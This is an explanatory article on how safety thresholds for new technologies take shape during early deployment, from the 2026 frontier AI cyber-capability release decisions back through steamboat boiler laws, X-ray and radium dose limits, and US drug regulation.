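# How AI safety standards are set during early deployment, before thresholds settle

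## What a safety threshold is, and why new products lack one

A safety threshold is a stated level of risk, capability or some other measure at which someone must restrict, change or withhold a product. New products usually reach the public before their thresholds are set. During this interval, called *early deployment*, people already use the product, but no threshold is generally accepted or enforced, and each maker follows its own limit. Steam boilers, X-ray machines, medicines, aircraft and cars all went through it. Self-driving cars are still in it, as are the most capable general-purpose AI models, whose makers are called frontier developers.

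### One test, two decisions

In April 2026, two frontier developers reached opposite decisions about models that had gone through the same test. On 7 April, Anthropic announced in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that it would not make the model generally available, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model to a limited group of partners that maintain important software, for defensive work only. Sixteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with added safeguards and explained its reasoning in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

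The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran both models on a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts, when the record was three of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported three of ten for GPT-5.5 and six of ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview. Ten attempts are too few to separate such scores confidently, so the models seem much more similar on this test than the decisions about them.

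OpenAI decided by a published rule, its Preparedness Framework, which sets two levels for cyber skill, High and Critical. A model counts as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, a level at which it releases models with safeguards. Anthropic had no such rule. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that the company removed the cyber category from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 without ever having set a threshold for it. Anthropic noted in the system card that the policy did not require it to hold Mythos Preview back.

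Both policies are *safety frameworks*, published documents in which a frontier developer links thresholds to safeguards. Anthropic stopped at a level that was not in its framework. That level was a *private threshold*, the point at which one maker, on its own judgement, would hold back or add safeguards, whether or not it has published that point.

Differing thresholds are only part of the explanation, because the companies also had different evidence. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could, on its own, find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 large computing budgets to attack widely used, well-defended software, and it produced no working exploit of critical severity. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, Anthropic wrote that it first needed better ways to detect and block the model's most dangerous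 outputs, while OpenAI went ahead with an expanded set of safeguards. Neither company could point to an outside standard that would have made one of these decisions wrong.

### Compute, capability and risk

The word "threshold" covers several different measurements, and developers have mixed them up. In 2023, OpenAI used the name "risk thresholds" for limits it had defined by what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold.

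A *compute threshold* is a trigger defined by the number of operations a developer uses to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations. The main advantage of such a threshold is that a developer can forecast the number before training starts and count it easily afterwards. But compute measures risk only indirectly. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models make some harms easier, but neither link always holds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry's safety body, warns that better algorithms allow developers to build dangerous models with less compute, while a threshold based on size alone would make evaluators spend their time on many large models that are harmless. Koessler and her co-authors would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out the models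 that deserve a closer look.

A *capability threshold* is a trigger defined by what a model can do, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. It can be measured only once there is a model to test, so the measurement comes later than a compute count, although developers also test unfinished versions during training. Harm also depends on other conditions. For example, a model that can attack a network does damage only if somebody with bad intentions has access to it and the network's owner has poor defences. AISI's 32-step exercise could overstate or understate what an attacker would achieve with a model. The simulated network has no active defenders and the attacker starts inside it, so a success there may not carry over to a well-guarded bank. But scores were still rising at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) per attempt, so a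 patient attacker might get more out of the model than the testers did.

A *risk threshold* is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, often stated as expected harm per year. It directly limits the harm people care about. Other industries have used such limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues report that in the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Industries that set two limits like these commonly require operators whose risk falls between them to reduce it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The weakness of a risk threshold is that, before release, the risk can be estimated only from models and expert opinion. Firmer estimates depend on data from the accidents that the threshold was meant to prevent.

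Koessler and her co-authors therefore recommend combining risk and capability thresholds. A company first states how much risk it would accept. It then works out how a model could lead to harm, finds the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and uses that level as its capability threshold for everyday decisions. One argument for starting with risk is that a company that has set its limit in advance will find it harder to decide, once a model is finished, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. They accept that the company could still understate the risk in its estimate, and suggest having regulators verify it or giving each stage of an attack to a separate assessor so that nobody can manipulate the total.

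That reply has some force, but it also applies to capability thresholds, since a company chooses and runs its own tests. Still, an outsider can repeat a test more easily than an estimate. This is probably why capability thresholds have become the most common kind in safety frameworks, as the Frontier Model Forum reports, even though hardly anyone defends them as the ideal measure.

### From a test result to a risk figure

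The basic formula for a risk figure is short:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

An example with invented numbers shows how a capability finding enters an estimate of harm. Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on the networks of small firms. Each attempt has a 50% chance of getting in. If it gets in, it has a 40% chance of spreading through the network, and if it spreads, a 10% chance of extracting the data. The chance that all three phases succeed is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2%. If each successful attack costs the victim $500,000, expected harm without AI is 1,000 × 0.02 × $500,000, or $10 million a year.

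Suppose testers then find that a new model raises success in the last phase from 10% to 20%, which doubles the chance of a complete attack to 4%. The model also attracts people who would not otherwise have tried, raising attempts to 1,500. Expected harm becomes 1,500 × 0.04 × $500,000, or $30 million. The extra $20 million is the model's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what is already possible with other available tools and models. Given the same test results, a developer that limits marginal risk to $25 million would release the model, and one with a limit of $15 million would not.

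The result also depends on the *release condition*, meaning how the developer makes the model available: for internal use, to vetted users, through a public interface or as downloadable weights (the files of numbers that make up the model). Anterola and colleagues handle this with a multiplier. Public access counts as 1 and vetted access as less. Downloadable weights can count as more, because anyone can copy them and strip out the safeguards. With invented multipliers, the example continues like this:

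| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm per year | Developer with a $15m limit | Developer with a $25m limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users | 0.1 | $2m | releases | releases |
| Public interface | 1 | $20m | withholds | releases |
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $40m | withholds | withholds |

The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues describe their success rates, attack volumes and multipliers as illustrative starting values. Even the harm that exists without AI is uncertain. They use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime damage, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion.

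Another difficulty with marginal risk is choosing the baseline, which could be a world without AI or one that already contains competitors' models. Koessler and her co-authors warn that if each developer's baseline includes the models it expects rivals to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Each release would then seem to add little risk compared with the one before.

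### Why nobody agrees at the start

The most obvious reason new products lack a safety threshold is that they have no long accident record. Aviation regulators can draw on long experience of how aircraft fail, but frontier AI has had few incidents, and the harms that worry people most are rare, severe and sometimes unprecedented. A new product can go a long time without a disaster because it is safe or because it has been lucky, and for rare events a short record is not enough to tell which.

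The expertise needed to set a threshold is also split between developers and governments. Developers know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence on hostile groups and on weak points in society. A sound risk estimate needs both kinds of knowledge, and developers have a financial interest in the result. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) reports how 166 experts responded to 98 statements in autumn 2024. Respondents generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that conflicts of interest could distort the process, but they reached no consensus on how to justify a particular threshold. The survey did not cover whether thresholds are a good tool in the first place, though some participants raised doubts unprompted.

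People accept more risk from a product that does more good, so a dispute about its benefits is also a dispute about the threshold. Maritime regulators dealt with this by borrowing a ratio of risk to benefit from aviation, using company revenue as a proxy for benefit. Koessler and her co-authors doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may miss much of the value of a scientific advance. There is also no single number to copy from older industries. The acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people varies 100,000-fold across industries and countries, from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion.

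David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is young, people can still control it but do not know enough about its harmful social effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". In one of his examples, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. Collingridge advised decision-makers to give up on perfect foresight and to prefer choices that they can recognize as mistakes and reverse cheaply.

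The main criticism of the Collingridge dilemma is that it overstates both halves. Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt argued in 2010 that it depends on assumptions about timing, knowledge and power that need not hold. People often know something useful early on, and they often keep some control later. The events of April 2026 partly support the critics, since tests revealed a dangerous skill before wide release and Anthropic chose a form of access that it could later widen or withdraw. A developer that releases downloadable weights loses that control because it cannot recall the copies. There is also little time to learn. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

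People disagree about who must make a product safe as well as how safe it must be. Suppose a criminal uses one company's model, through a second company's app, to break into the computers of a hospital that had not updated its software. *Unclear responsibility* means that several parties contributed to a risk and no rule determines which of them must prevent it or pay for it. Developers can fairly object that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has more uses than its maker could foresee or police. Koessler and her co-authors call this a valid concern and answer that regulators must specify which harms count. They think the case for holding the developer to a limit is strongest when a single event could cause large-scale harm and no company further down the supply chain could bear responsibility for it.

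### How one maker's limit becomes everyone's

A private threshold can spread when competitors copy it because it looks responsible or because customers have come to expect it. Insurers can spread it by refusing to cover makers that fall short, or by charging them more. Professional bodies write limits into the codes their members follow. Courts spread thresholds case by case, because a judge deciding whether a maker was careless will often look at what careful makers in the same trade already do. Legislation applies most widely, because it also binds companies that never agreed to the limit.

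Of these, imitation has moved fastest in AI. The first companies published safety frameworks in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counts twelve companies with one by December 2025. They mostly copied the practice of having thresholds, and the levels and units still differ. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to additional expected harm, while OpenAI's refers to what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold.

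Looser practice can also spread. A company that breaches its own safety norm several times without visible harm may come to see the breach as normal, which sociologists call *normalisation of deviance*. Its competitors then feel pressure to match it. As a remedy, Anterola and colleagues propose a *common floor*, a minimum threshold measured the same way for all developers. Any developer may set a stricter one.

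## Boilers and X-rays: engineers and physicians set the first limits, 1830 to 1934

By the 1820s, steamboats with high-pressure boilers carried passengers along the Mississippi and the Ohio, but nobody had agreed how much pressure a boiler could safely hold. Engineers also disagreed about why boilers burst, so it was hard to know what to limit. In 1824 a boiler on the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people, and members of the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines from steamboats. The proposal failed that session, partly because Congress had almost no information about steam engines, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. A ban would probably have missed much of the danger. Up to 1832, low-pressure boilers had injured more people than high-pressure ones, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois,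 Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), though that count doesn't adjust for how many of each were in use.

### Why boilers burst

Many people believed that boilers exploded because water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. Others thought that water pumped into a boiler full of very hot, dry steam flashed into vapour at enormous pressure. Still others blamed the crews. Trained engineers were scarce on the western rivers, some had served an apprenticeship of only three months, and newspapers and passengers accused them of drunkenness and neglect.

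In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis, killing about 60 people, and the House asked the Treasury to investigate. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a young Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to run experiments. This was probably the first federal grant for scientific research. From 1831 to 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tested competing theories of why boilers exploded and blew up boilers in a quarry outside the city.

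The experiments disproved both physical theories. Water did not decompose inside the boiler, and injecting water into hot, dry steam lowered the pressure. Adding more water lowered it further. The team also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure. That result justified a pressure limit, which would do little against a chemical explosion but would help if ordinary steam pressure could tear open weakened iron.

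Low water was a common cause of weakened iron. A steamboat's water pump ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning at the dock to save time, so the water level fell and the fire overheated the metal it no longer covered. Most explosions therefore happened at or near docks. River engineers knew from experience that low water was dangerous, but they did not know why. The remedy was a separately driven pump, nicknamed the "doctor", which kept feeding the boiler while the boat stood still.

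The institute published its report on the experiments in its own journal and in a separate run of 500 copies, but few people on the rivers read it. In 1849, when Congress had already passed one boiler law, the Commissioner of Patents reprinted long extracts in a report of his own, which ran to 10,000 copies.

### The acts of 1838 and 1852

In April 1838 an explosion on the steamboat *Moselle* near Cincinnati killed 151 people, and the House took up a bill that the Senate had passed earlier that year. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a history of the steamboat laws, lists the obstacles: steamboat owners opposed regulation, experts disagreed about causes, and members of Congress doubted their power to interfere with private property. The bill became the first U.S. federal safety regulation.

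The law required inspectors to look at each boiler twice a year but set no threshold or other criteria for passing or failing it. Their only pay was a $5 fee from the owner for each inspection. Many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could learn little by looking, because a boiler's appearance does not show how much pressure it will withstand.

Congress set clearer rules on blame than on safety. Owners were liable for damages, and employees could face manslaughter charges if their negligence killed someone. In a lawsuit, the explosion itself counted as evidence of negligence, so the owner had to show otherwise. Yet victims seldom received compensation because they brought few suits, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

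Congress tried again in 1852. The reference article *Steamboat Act of 1852* gives a toll of more than 700 deaths from seven explosions in the preceding eight months. The figures that Langlois and colleagues use imply only about 240 explosion deaths on the western rivers in the whole of 1852, so either most of those people died elsewhere or the toll is too high. The new law differed from the old one in almost every important respect:

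| | 1838 act | 1852 act |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Twice a year, no criteria | Yearly test at 1.5 times working pressure |
| Highest working pressure | None set | 110 pounds per square inch (psi) |
| Who paid for inspection | The owner | The government |
| Engineers | Liable to manslaughter charges | Needed a licence |
| Explosion as evidence of negligence | Yes | No |

In the yearly test, an inspector filled the boiler with water and pumped up the pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split instead of exploding as it would if full of steam. Each boat also needed a safety valve in a locked case so the crew couldn't tamper with it, and builders had to use iron plate stamped with its quality.

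Western owners supported much of this. They wanted the government to pay for inspections, and they persuaded Congress to drop the presumption that an explosion meant negligence. They also pushed for licensing, which Langlois and colleagues suggest may have kept owners from undercutting one another by hiring unqualified engineers. Working engineers, however, fought the Evans safety guard, a patented device that the Treasury introduced under the act (Bernhardt, *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, 2008).

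### How much the 1852 act achieved

Raw death counts would be misleading here, because river traffic grew enormously. Langlois and colleagues therefore divided explosions and deaths on the western rivers by the distance that passengers and crew travelled. Averaged over eight-year periods, their yearly rates come out like this:

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
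|---|---|---|
| 1829–1836 | 28 | 273 |
| 1837–1844 | 13 | 147 |
| 1845–1852 | 8.7 | 96 |
| 1853–1860 | 2.3 | 28 |

Explosions became about three-quarters less frequent after the 1852 act, but the rate had already been falling for decades. The economists could detect no effect from the 1838 act. To estimate the effect of the 1852 act, they projected the earlier trend forward and found that the boats would have averaged 6.4 explosions per billion person-miles from 1853 to 1860. The actual rate was little more than 2. By this estimate, the earlier trend accounts for a little over a third of the fall, and the change after 1852 accounts for the rest.

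The projected rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853 but less than twice the actual rate by 1860, so the act may have hastened improvements that owners would eventually have made anyway. The calculation also cannot separate the act's effect from that of other changes around 1852, such as doctor pumps, glass water gauges and stronger boiler ends, which all came into wide use in the few years before the act.

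Langlois and colleagues still think the act made a real difference, mainly through the pressure test. They also suggest that government research may have done more for safety than regulation did. This is plausible, but their statistics do not test it because they include no measure of how far the research had spread.

### Insurers and a code for factory boilers

The steamboat laws did not cover factories, where regular inspection came largely from insurers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sold factory owners insurance and inspections together. In Britain that year, the engineer Marten's *On Steam Boiler Explosions and their Records* also presented inspection as a way to prevent explosions.

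An insurer had more reason to inspect carefully than the officials of 1838, who lost nothing if a boiler burst. It could also refuse to cover a boiler run above a certain pressure, which made its private threshold a condition for every customer. But an owner with a dangerous boiler could go without insurance, and where a policy covered only property, the insurer had little financial stake in the workers' lives.

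Boiler explosions remained common. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), counts more than 2,000 in the decade after ASME was founded in 1880. Steam engines typically ran at 80 psi by 1890, up from 30 psi in 1850, and many owners raised the pressure to get more work from their boilers.

In doing so they used up the boiler's *safety factor*, which is the pressure at which it would burst divided by the pressure at which it runs. A boiler that would burst at 500 psi has a safety factor of 5 at 100 psi and only 4 at 125 psi. That sounds like a simple basis for a common threshold, but rule-makers did not all calculate the bursting pressure in the same way. For a cylindrical boiler it is:

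bursting pressure = 2 × strength of the metal × plate thickness × seam efficiency ÷ diameter

Seam efficiency is the strength of the riveted joint as a fraction of the strength of solid plate. With a single row of rivets it could be as low as 56%. The typical western steamboat boiler was 42 inches in diameter, with iron a quarter of an inch thick. If the iron tears at 50,000 psi, the solid plate would burst at 595 psi and the seam at 333 psi. Three American rules would have allowed very different pressures in that same shell:

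| Rule | Calculation | Pressure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1852 act | Fixed maximum | 110 psi |
| Federal steamboat rule of the 1870s | One-sixth of plate strength | 99 psi |
| First ASME code | One-fifth of seam strength | 67 psi |

The rule with a safety factor of six was looser than the rule with a factor of five because it did not account for the weakness of the seam. A buyer could therefore learn little from a maker's safety factor without knowing how the maker had calculated it.

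On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The four-storey building collapsed and burned, trapping workers under timber and machinery (City of Brockton, *The Grover Disaster*, 2018). ASME, which dates the explosion to 10 March, gives 58 deaths and 117 injuries. The boiler was old, and according to the New England Historical Society, the operators had just switched off a newer one for maintenance. One could blame the builder for how the old boiler was built, the owner for keeping it as a spare, or the engineers for how they ran it.

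Massachusetts responded in 1907 by creating a Board of Boiler Rules, with members from boiler makers, owners, insurers and operating engineers. The board wrote detailed construction requirements, and Ohio followed with similar rules in 1911. Other states and cities had different rules or none, so a boiler that was legal in one place could be illegal in the next. This was expensive for manufacturers, who became some of the strongest supporters of a uniform standard.

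ASME appointed a committee in 1911 and published its first boiler code, 114 pages long, in 1915. It required new boilers to have a safety factor of five, calculated from the weakest part of the shell. The code put much of the burden on builders, whom the steamboat acts had largely left alone. ASME, a professional society, could not compel anyone to follow the code, but states and cities gave it legal force by writing it into their own rules, and insurers' inspectors checked boilers against it.

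The effect of the code on factory deaths is harder to estimate than the effect of the 1852 act. ASME's count of 2,000 explosions does not include the number of boilers in use, which a fair comparison would need for both before and after 1915. Steel was also replacing iron in these decades, and electric motors were replacing steam engines in factories. If the steamboats are any guide, explosions would have become somewhat rarer without the code. But the code clearly gave a divided industry one threshold, calculated in one way, which insurers and state governments could then spread.

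### A limit taken from reddened skin

The harm from a boiler explosion is obvious at once, but X-rays can cause a cancer that appears decades later. The first X-ray injuries appeared quickly, however. Physicians reported inflamed skin on a hand in January 1896, within weeks of Wilhelm Röntgen's first paper on the rays (Hamada and Fujimichi, 2014, *Classification of radiation effects for dose limitation purposes*). Early users had no instrument for measuring the rays, so some judged a tube's output by putting a hand in the beam and watching the skin redden.

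The first recommended dose limit, in 1902, was roughly 10 rad per day (the rad is a later unit of absorbed radiation). The limit was based on what people could easily detect, which was the smallest amount that would visibly fog a photographic plate, and it had no biological basis.

Radiologists had their own strong reasons to want protection. Lauriston Taylor, the physicist who led the US government's early X-ray research, recalled in the National Bureau of Standards' *X-Ray Measurements and Protection 1913-1964* (1981) that they acted almost out of desperation, because they feared having to give up X-rays altogether if they could not control them. The German radiological society issued protective advice in 1913 and the British one in 1915. Meinhold's *The Evolution of Radiation Protection* summarizes this early guidance as enclosing X-ray tubes, no longer testing them with the hand, and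 leaving the work to qualified physicians. The last point protected patients, and also the profession's position against competitors. None of this advice included a maximum dose.

The physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed one at a meeting of American radiologists in September 1924 and published it the next year. He studied physicians and technicians who worked behind shielding. From the current and voltage of their tubes, the filters, the distance and the hours of exposure, he estimated how much radiation reached them. His unit was the *erythema dose*, the amount that reddens skin. He then reasoned in two steps:

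1. The workers received about one-tenth of an erythema dose per month and showed no sign of injury.
2. Dividing by ten for safety gives a limit of one-hundredth of an erythema dose per month.

He called this a "tolerance dose", one that the body could bear indefinitely without harm. The roentgen, a unit based on how strongly X-rays ionize air, became official only in 1928. Physicists then put the erythema dose at about 600 roentgens, and Meinhold shows the conversion:

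600 roentgens ÷ 100 ÷ 30 days = 0.2 roentgens per day

The Swedish physicist Rolf Sievert independently arrived at a limit of one-tenth of an erythema dose per year, or about 0.16 roentgens per day. The agreement was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because Sievert had used a similar approach and both men could have made the same mistake.

The first step was weak because Mutscheller had found a dose at which he saw no injuries but had no data on the dose at which injuries began. A small group of healthy workers is poor evidence of safety. Even if the true injury rate were 26%, for example, there would be about a 5% chance that ten workers would all be unhurt. It was also too early to rule out delayed harm, because solid tumours caused by radiation tend to appear 25 to 40 years after exposure, and in 1924 X-rays had been known for only 29 years. Dividing by ten allowed for some error, but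 Mutscheller had no data from which to calculate how large the margin needed to be.

### Two limits for one danger

By 1934 the profession had organizations that could turn his estimate into a standard. Radiologists had set up an international protection committee in 1928, the forerunner of today's International Commission on Radiological Protection. An American committee, now the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), followed in 1929. Each medical society on it named a radiologist and a physicist, and equipment manufacturers chose two members. In 1934 the international committee adopted a limit of 0.2 roentgens per day for workers, and the American committee adopted 0.1.

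Sources disagree about why the American limit was lower. Meinhold reports that Taylor proposed the lower figure because of the uncertainty. Another explanation is that the Americans measured the rays in open air, while the international committee measured them at the surface of the body, which scatters some rays back and raises the reading. If so, the two limits were nearly the same. Either way, the Americans did not have new evidence of harm at 0.2. Sources also differ on the date of the American limit. The National Academies' *Radiation in Medicine* (1996) places it in 1936, the year the American committee published it.

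Practical needs also affected the numbers. The radium specialist Gioacchino Failla accepted a limit of 0.1 roentgens per day for the body but said that people who handled radium would need a limit of 5 for their fingers. The committee agreed to both, allowing the fingers fifty times the dose allowed for the rest of the body.

Neither committee could enforce its limit. Serwer (2024) notes in *Could the Norms for International Radiation Protection Be a Model for Pharmaceuticals?* that the international body has set widely respected norms for almost a century without legal authority. The American limit still became the working standard for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, which exposed people to radiation on a scale the American committee had not considered.

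### The radium dial painters

The 1934 limits applied to rays from outside the body. Knowledge of radium's effects inside the body came largely from factory workers. During and after the First World War, young women in Orange, New Jersey, painted watch and instrument dials with a luminous mixture of radium and zinc sulphide. They shaped their brushes to a point with their lips and swallowed a little paint each time.

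Specialists already knew that radium could cause burns from outside the body. Elizabeth Hughes, who measured radium for the company, had learned this at the US Bureau of Standards in 1919 (Coursey, 2022, *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters*). But many physicians thought that swallowing it was beneficial. The American Medical Association approved radium solutions for internal use in 1914 and did not withdraw its approval until 1932. Herman Schlundt, a chemist who advised the company, swallowed radium to see how fast his body would clear it.

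In 1922 the US Public Health Service began an 18-month study of radium workers at the bureau. The investigators tested the workers' blood and recommended fans to clear radioactive gas, but they did not realize that the body stores radium in bones and teeth, as it does calcium.

A few dozen dial painters then developed anaemia and diseased jaws. Coursey writes that company managers at first denied any connection with radium, and academic scientists, public health officials and physicians supported them. In 1928 a group of the women took the United States Radium Corporation to court in New Jersey, where Hughes testified about the radium she had measured in their bodies. The company settled with five of them that year without admitting liability, paying each $10,000 plus a pension and medical costs. No court ruled on whether the company was to blame, and the scientists and physicians who had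 vouched for radium paid nothing. A decade later, a state commission in Illinois held another employer, the Radium Dial Company, responsible for the illness of the dial painter Catherine Donohue.

The painters' injuries led to the first limit on radium inside the body. The physicist Robley Evans had begun measuring radium in living people in 1932, and by 1941 the American committee had 27 cases to review. The seven people with less than 0.5 micrograms in their bodies showed no effect, while those with 1.2 to 23 micrograms had injuries of varying severity. The committee took 1 microgram as the level at which harm began and set the limit at a tenth of that. Its members then applied an informal test to the result, saying, "We would feel confident if our wife or daughter were the subject."

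The limit of 0.1 micrograms was based on only 27 cases, yet it was still essentially in use half a century later. It probably lasted because Evans had data on both injured and uninjured people, many of whom had carried radium in their bones for years. He could therefore estimate roughly where harm began, which Mutscheller could not do because the technicians he studied were all healthy.

### Why the harmless dose was abandoned

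The "tolerance dose" assumed that radiation below some level harmed nobody. Doubts about this grew as geneticists studied mutations. In 1926 Hermann Muller found that X-rays increased mutations in fruit flies, and later experiments suggested that a smaller dose made genetic damage less likely but did not rule it out. In 1950 the international commission replaced the tolerance dose with a "maximum permissible dose", which, as Hamada and Fujimichi explain, did not assume a safe level.

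The limits for workers also fell. Mutscheller's figure was equivalent to about 70 rem per year (for X-rays, a rem is roughly equal to a roentgen), and the American limit of 1934 to about 30. In 1949 American, British and Canadian experts recommended a limit of 15 rem per year for bone marrow, and in 1957 the international commission recommended 5.

The limits were lowered partly because an early study of children born to survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan seemed to show genetic damage. Later analysis did not confirm the damage, but by then the survivors themselves were developing leukaemia and other cancers at higher rates, which justified the lower limits for a different reason.

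The reasoning changed again in 1977, when the commission set out to make radiation work no more dangerous than work in safe industries, where accidents killed about one worker in 10,000 per year. It estimated that each rem carried a one in 10,000 chance of fatal cancer and expected workers to receive less than 1 rem per year on average, so it kept the limit of 5 rem per year.

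## Medicines, aircraft and cars: governments set limits, 1937 to 1984

Engineers and physicians wrote the first boiler code and the first X-ray limits, and governments adopted them later. Government agencies set the limits for medicines, aircraft and cars themselves. The US Congress required manufacturers to prove a medicine was safe before selling it, but never said how much harm was acceptable. Aviation regulators set a numerical limit and found ways to check designs against it. Successive US administrations imposed and withdrew the same crash-protection rule for cars over fifteen years, until the Supreme Court required the government to explain its reasons.

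### The elixir of 1937

In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that patients had safely taken as tablets and powder for streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, and the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. Diethylene glycol, normally used as an antifreeze, destroys the kidneys. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that medical journals had already reported its toxicity and that a few simple animal tests would have revealed it.

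Massengill sent out 633 shipments, starting in early September. On 11 October, doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the poison. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to work finding the rest. The company had already sent telegrams asking for the product back without mentioning that it was lethal, and it sent a stronger warning only when the FDA insisted. Inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons Massengill had made. Those six gallons killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

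Selling a poisonous medicine was legal under the food and drugs law of 1906, which required no safety tests but did forbid false labels. An "elixir" was supposed to be a solution in alcohol, and Massengill's contained no alcohol, so the FDA could charge the company with misbranding and seize the stock. Ballentine notes that the agency would have had no legal power to recover the product if the company had called it a "solution".

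EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal* gives a slightly different account, reporting a guilty plea to 174 counts of "adulterating and misbranding". Under the 1906 law, however, a drug like this one counted as adulterated if its strength or purity fell below what the seller professed, so the adulteration charge also concerned the drug's description, not its danger. EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths* puts the fine at $26,000, the legal maximum, which works out to about $250 per death.

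The company's owner, Samuel Massengill, pointed out that his staff had made no manufacturing error and had met a legitimate professional demand. "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part," he said. The American Institute of the History of Pharmacy's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* describes how pharmacy magazines blamed physicians or manufacturers. Some physicians hid what had happened. One in South Carolina told an inspector that he had given the elixir to five people and that none had died, when in fact four had.

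### The burden of proof moves to the maker

By then, a replacement for the 1906 law had been before Congress for five years. FDA staff had put together an exhibition of legal products to show what the old law allowed, and a reporter named it the American Chamber of Horrors. According to FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, the exhibition included an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a radium tonic that slowly killed its users.

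The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of June 1938 required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. But if the agency did not object within 60 days, they could sell the drug.

That deadline put Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, under great pressure in 1960, when she received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She thought the safety evidence was inadequate and kept asking for more, which kept the application incomplete and stopped the 60 days from running out. She was still asking in late 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thousands of children abroad were born with them. In the United States, where the manufacturer had given the drug to doctors for trial use, investigators tied 17 such births to it.

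The US *Drug Amendments of 1962* then made it illegal to sell a new drug without a positive FDA decision. The agency had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing. The company also had to show that the drug worked, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The government could withdraw an approval if later evidence showed that a drug was unsafe, and suspend it at once in an emergency. If the FDA had already cleared a drug, it had to wait two years before it could remove the drug for lack of proof that it worked.

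| | 1906 law | 1938 act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker must show before sale | Nothing | Safety | Safety and effectiveness |
| If the FDA does not respond | Sale is legal anyway | Sale becomes legal after 60 days | Sale stays illegal |
| Power over drugs already on sale | Can seize mislabelled drugs | Can also suspend a clearance if the drug proves unsafe | Can also withdraw drugs that lack proof of effect |

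In these laws, Congress set a standard of proof rather than a maximum number of deaths per thousand patients, and FDA reviewers weigh harm against benefit for each drug. They can therefore approve a highly toxic cancer treatment and refuse a much less toxic sleeping pill. The drawback is that a company cannot calculate in advance whether its drug will pass.

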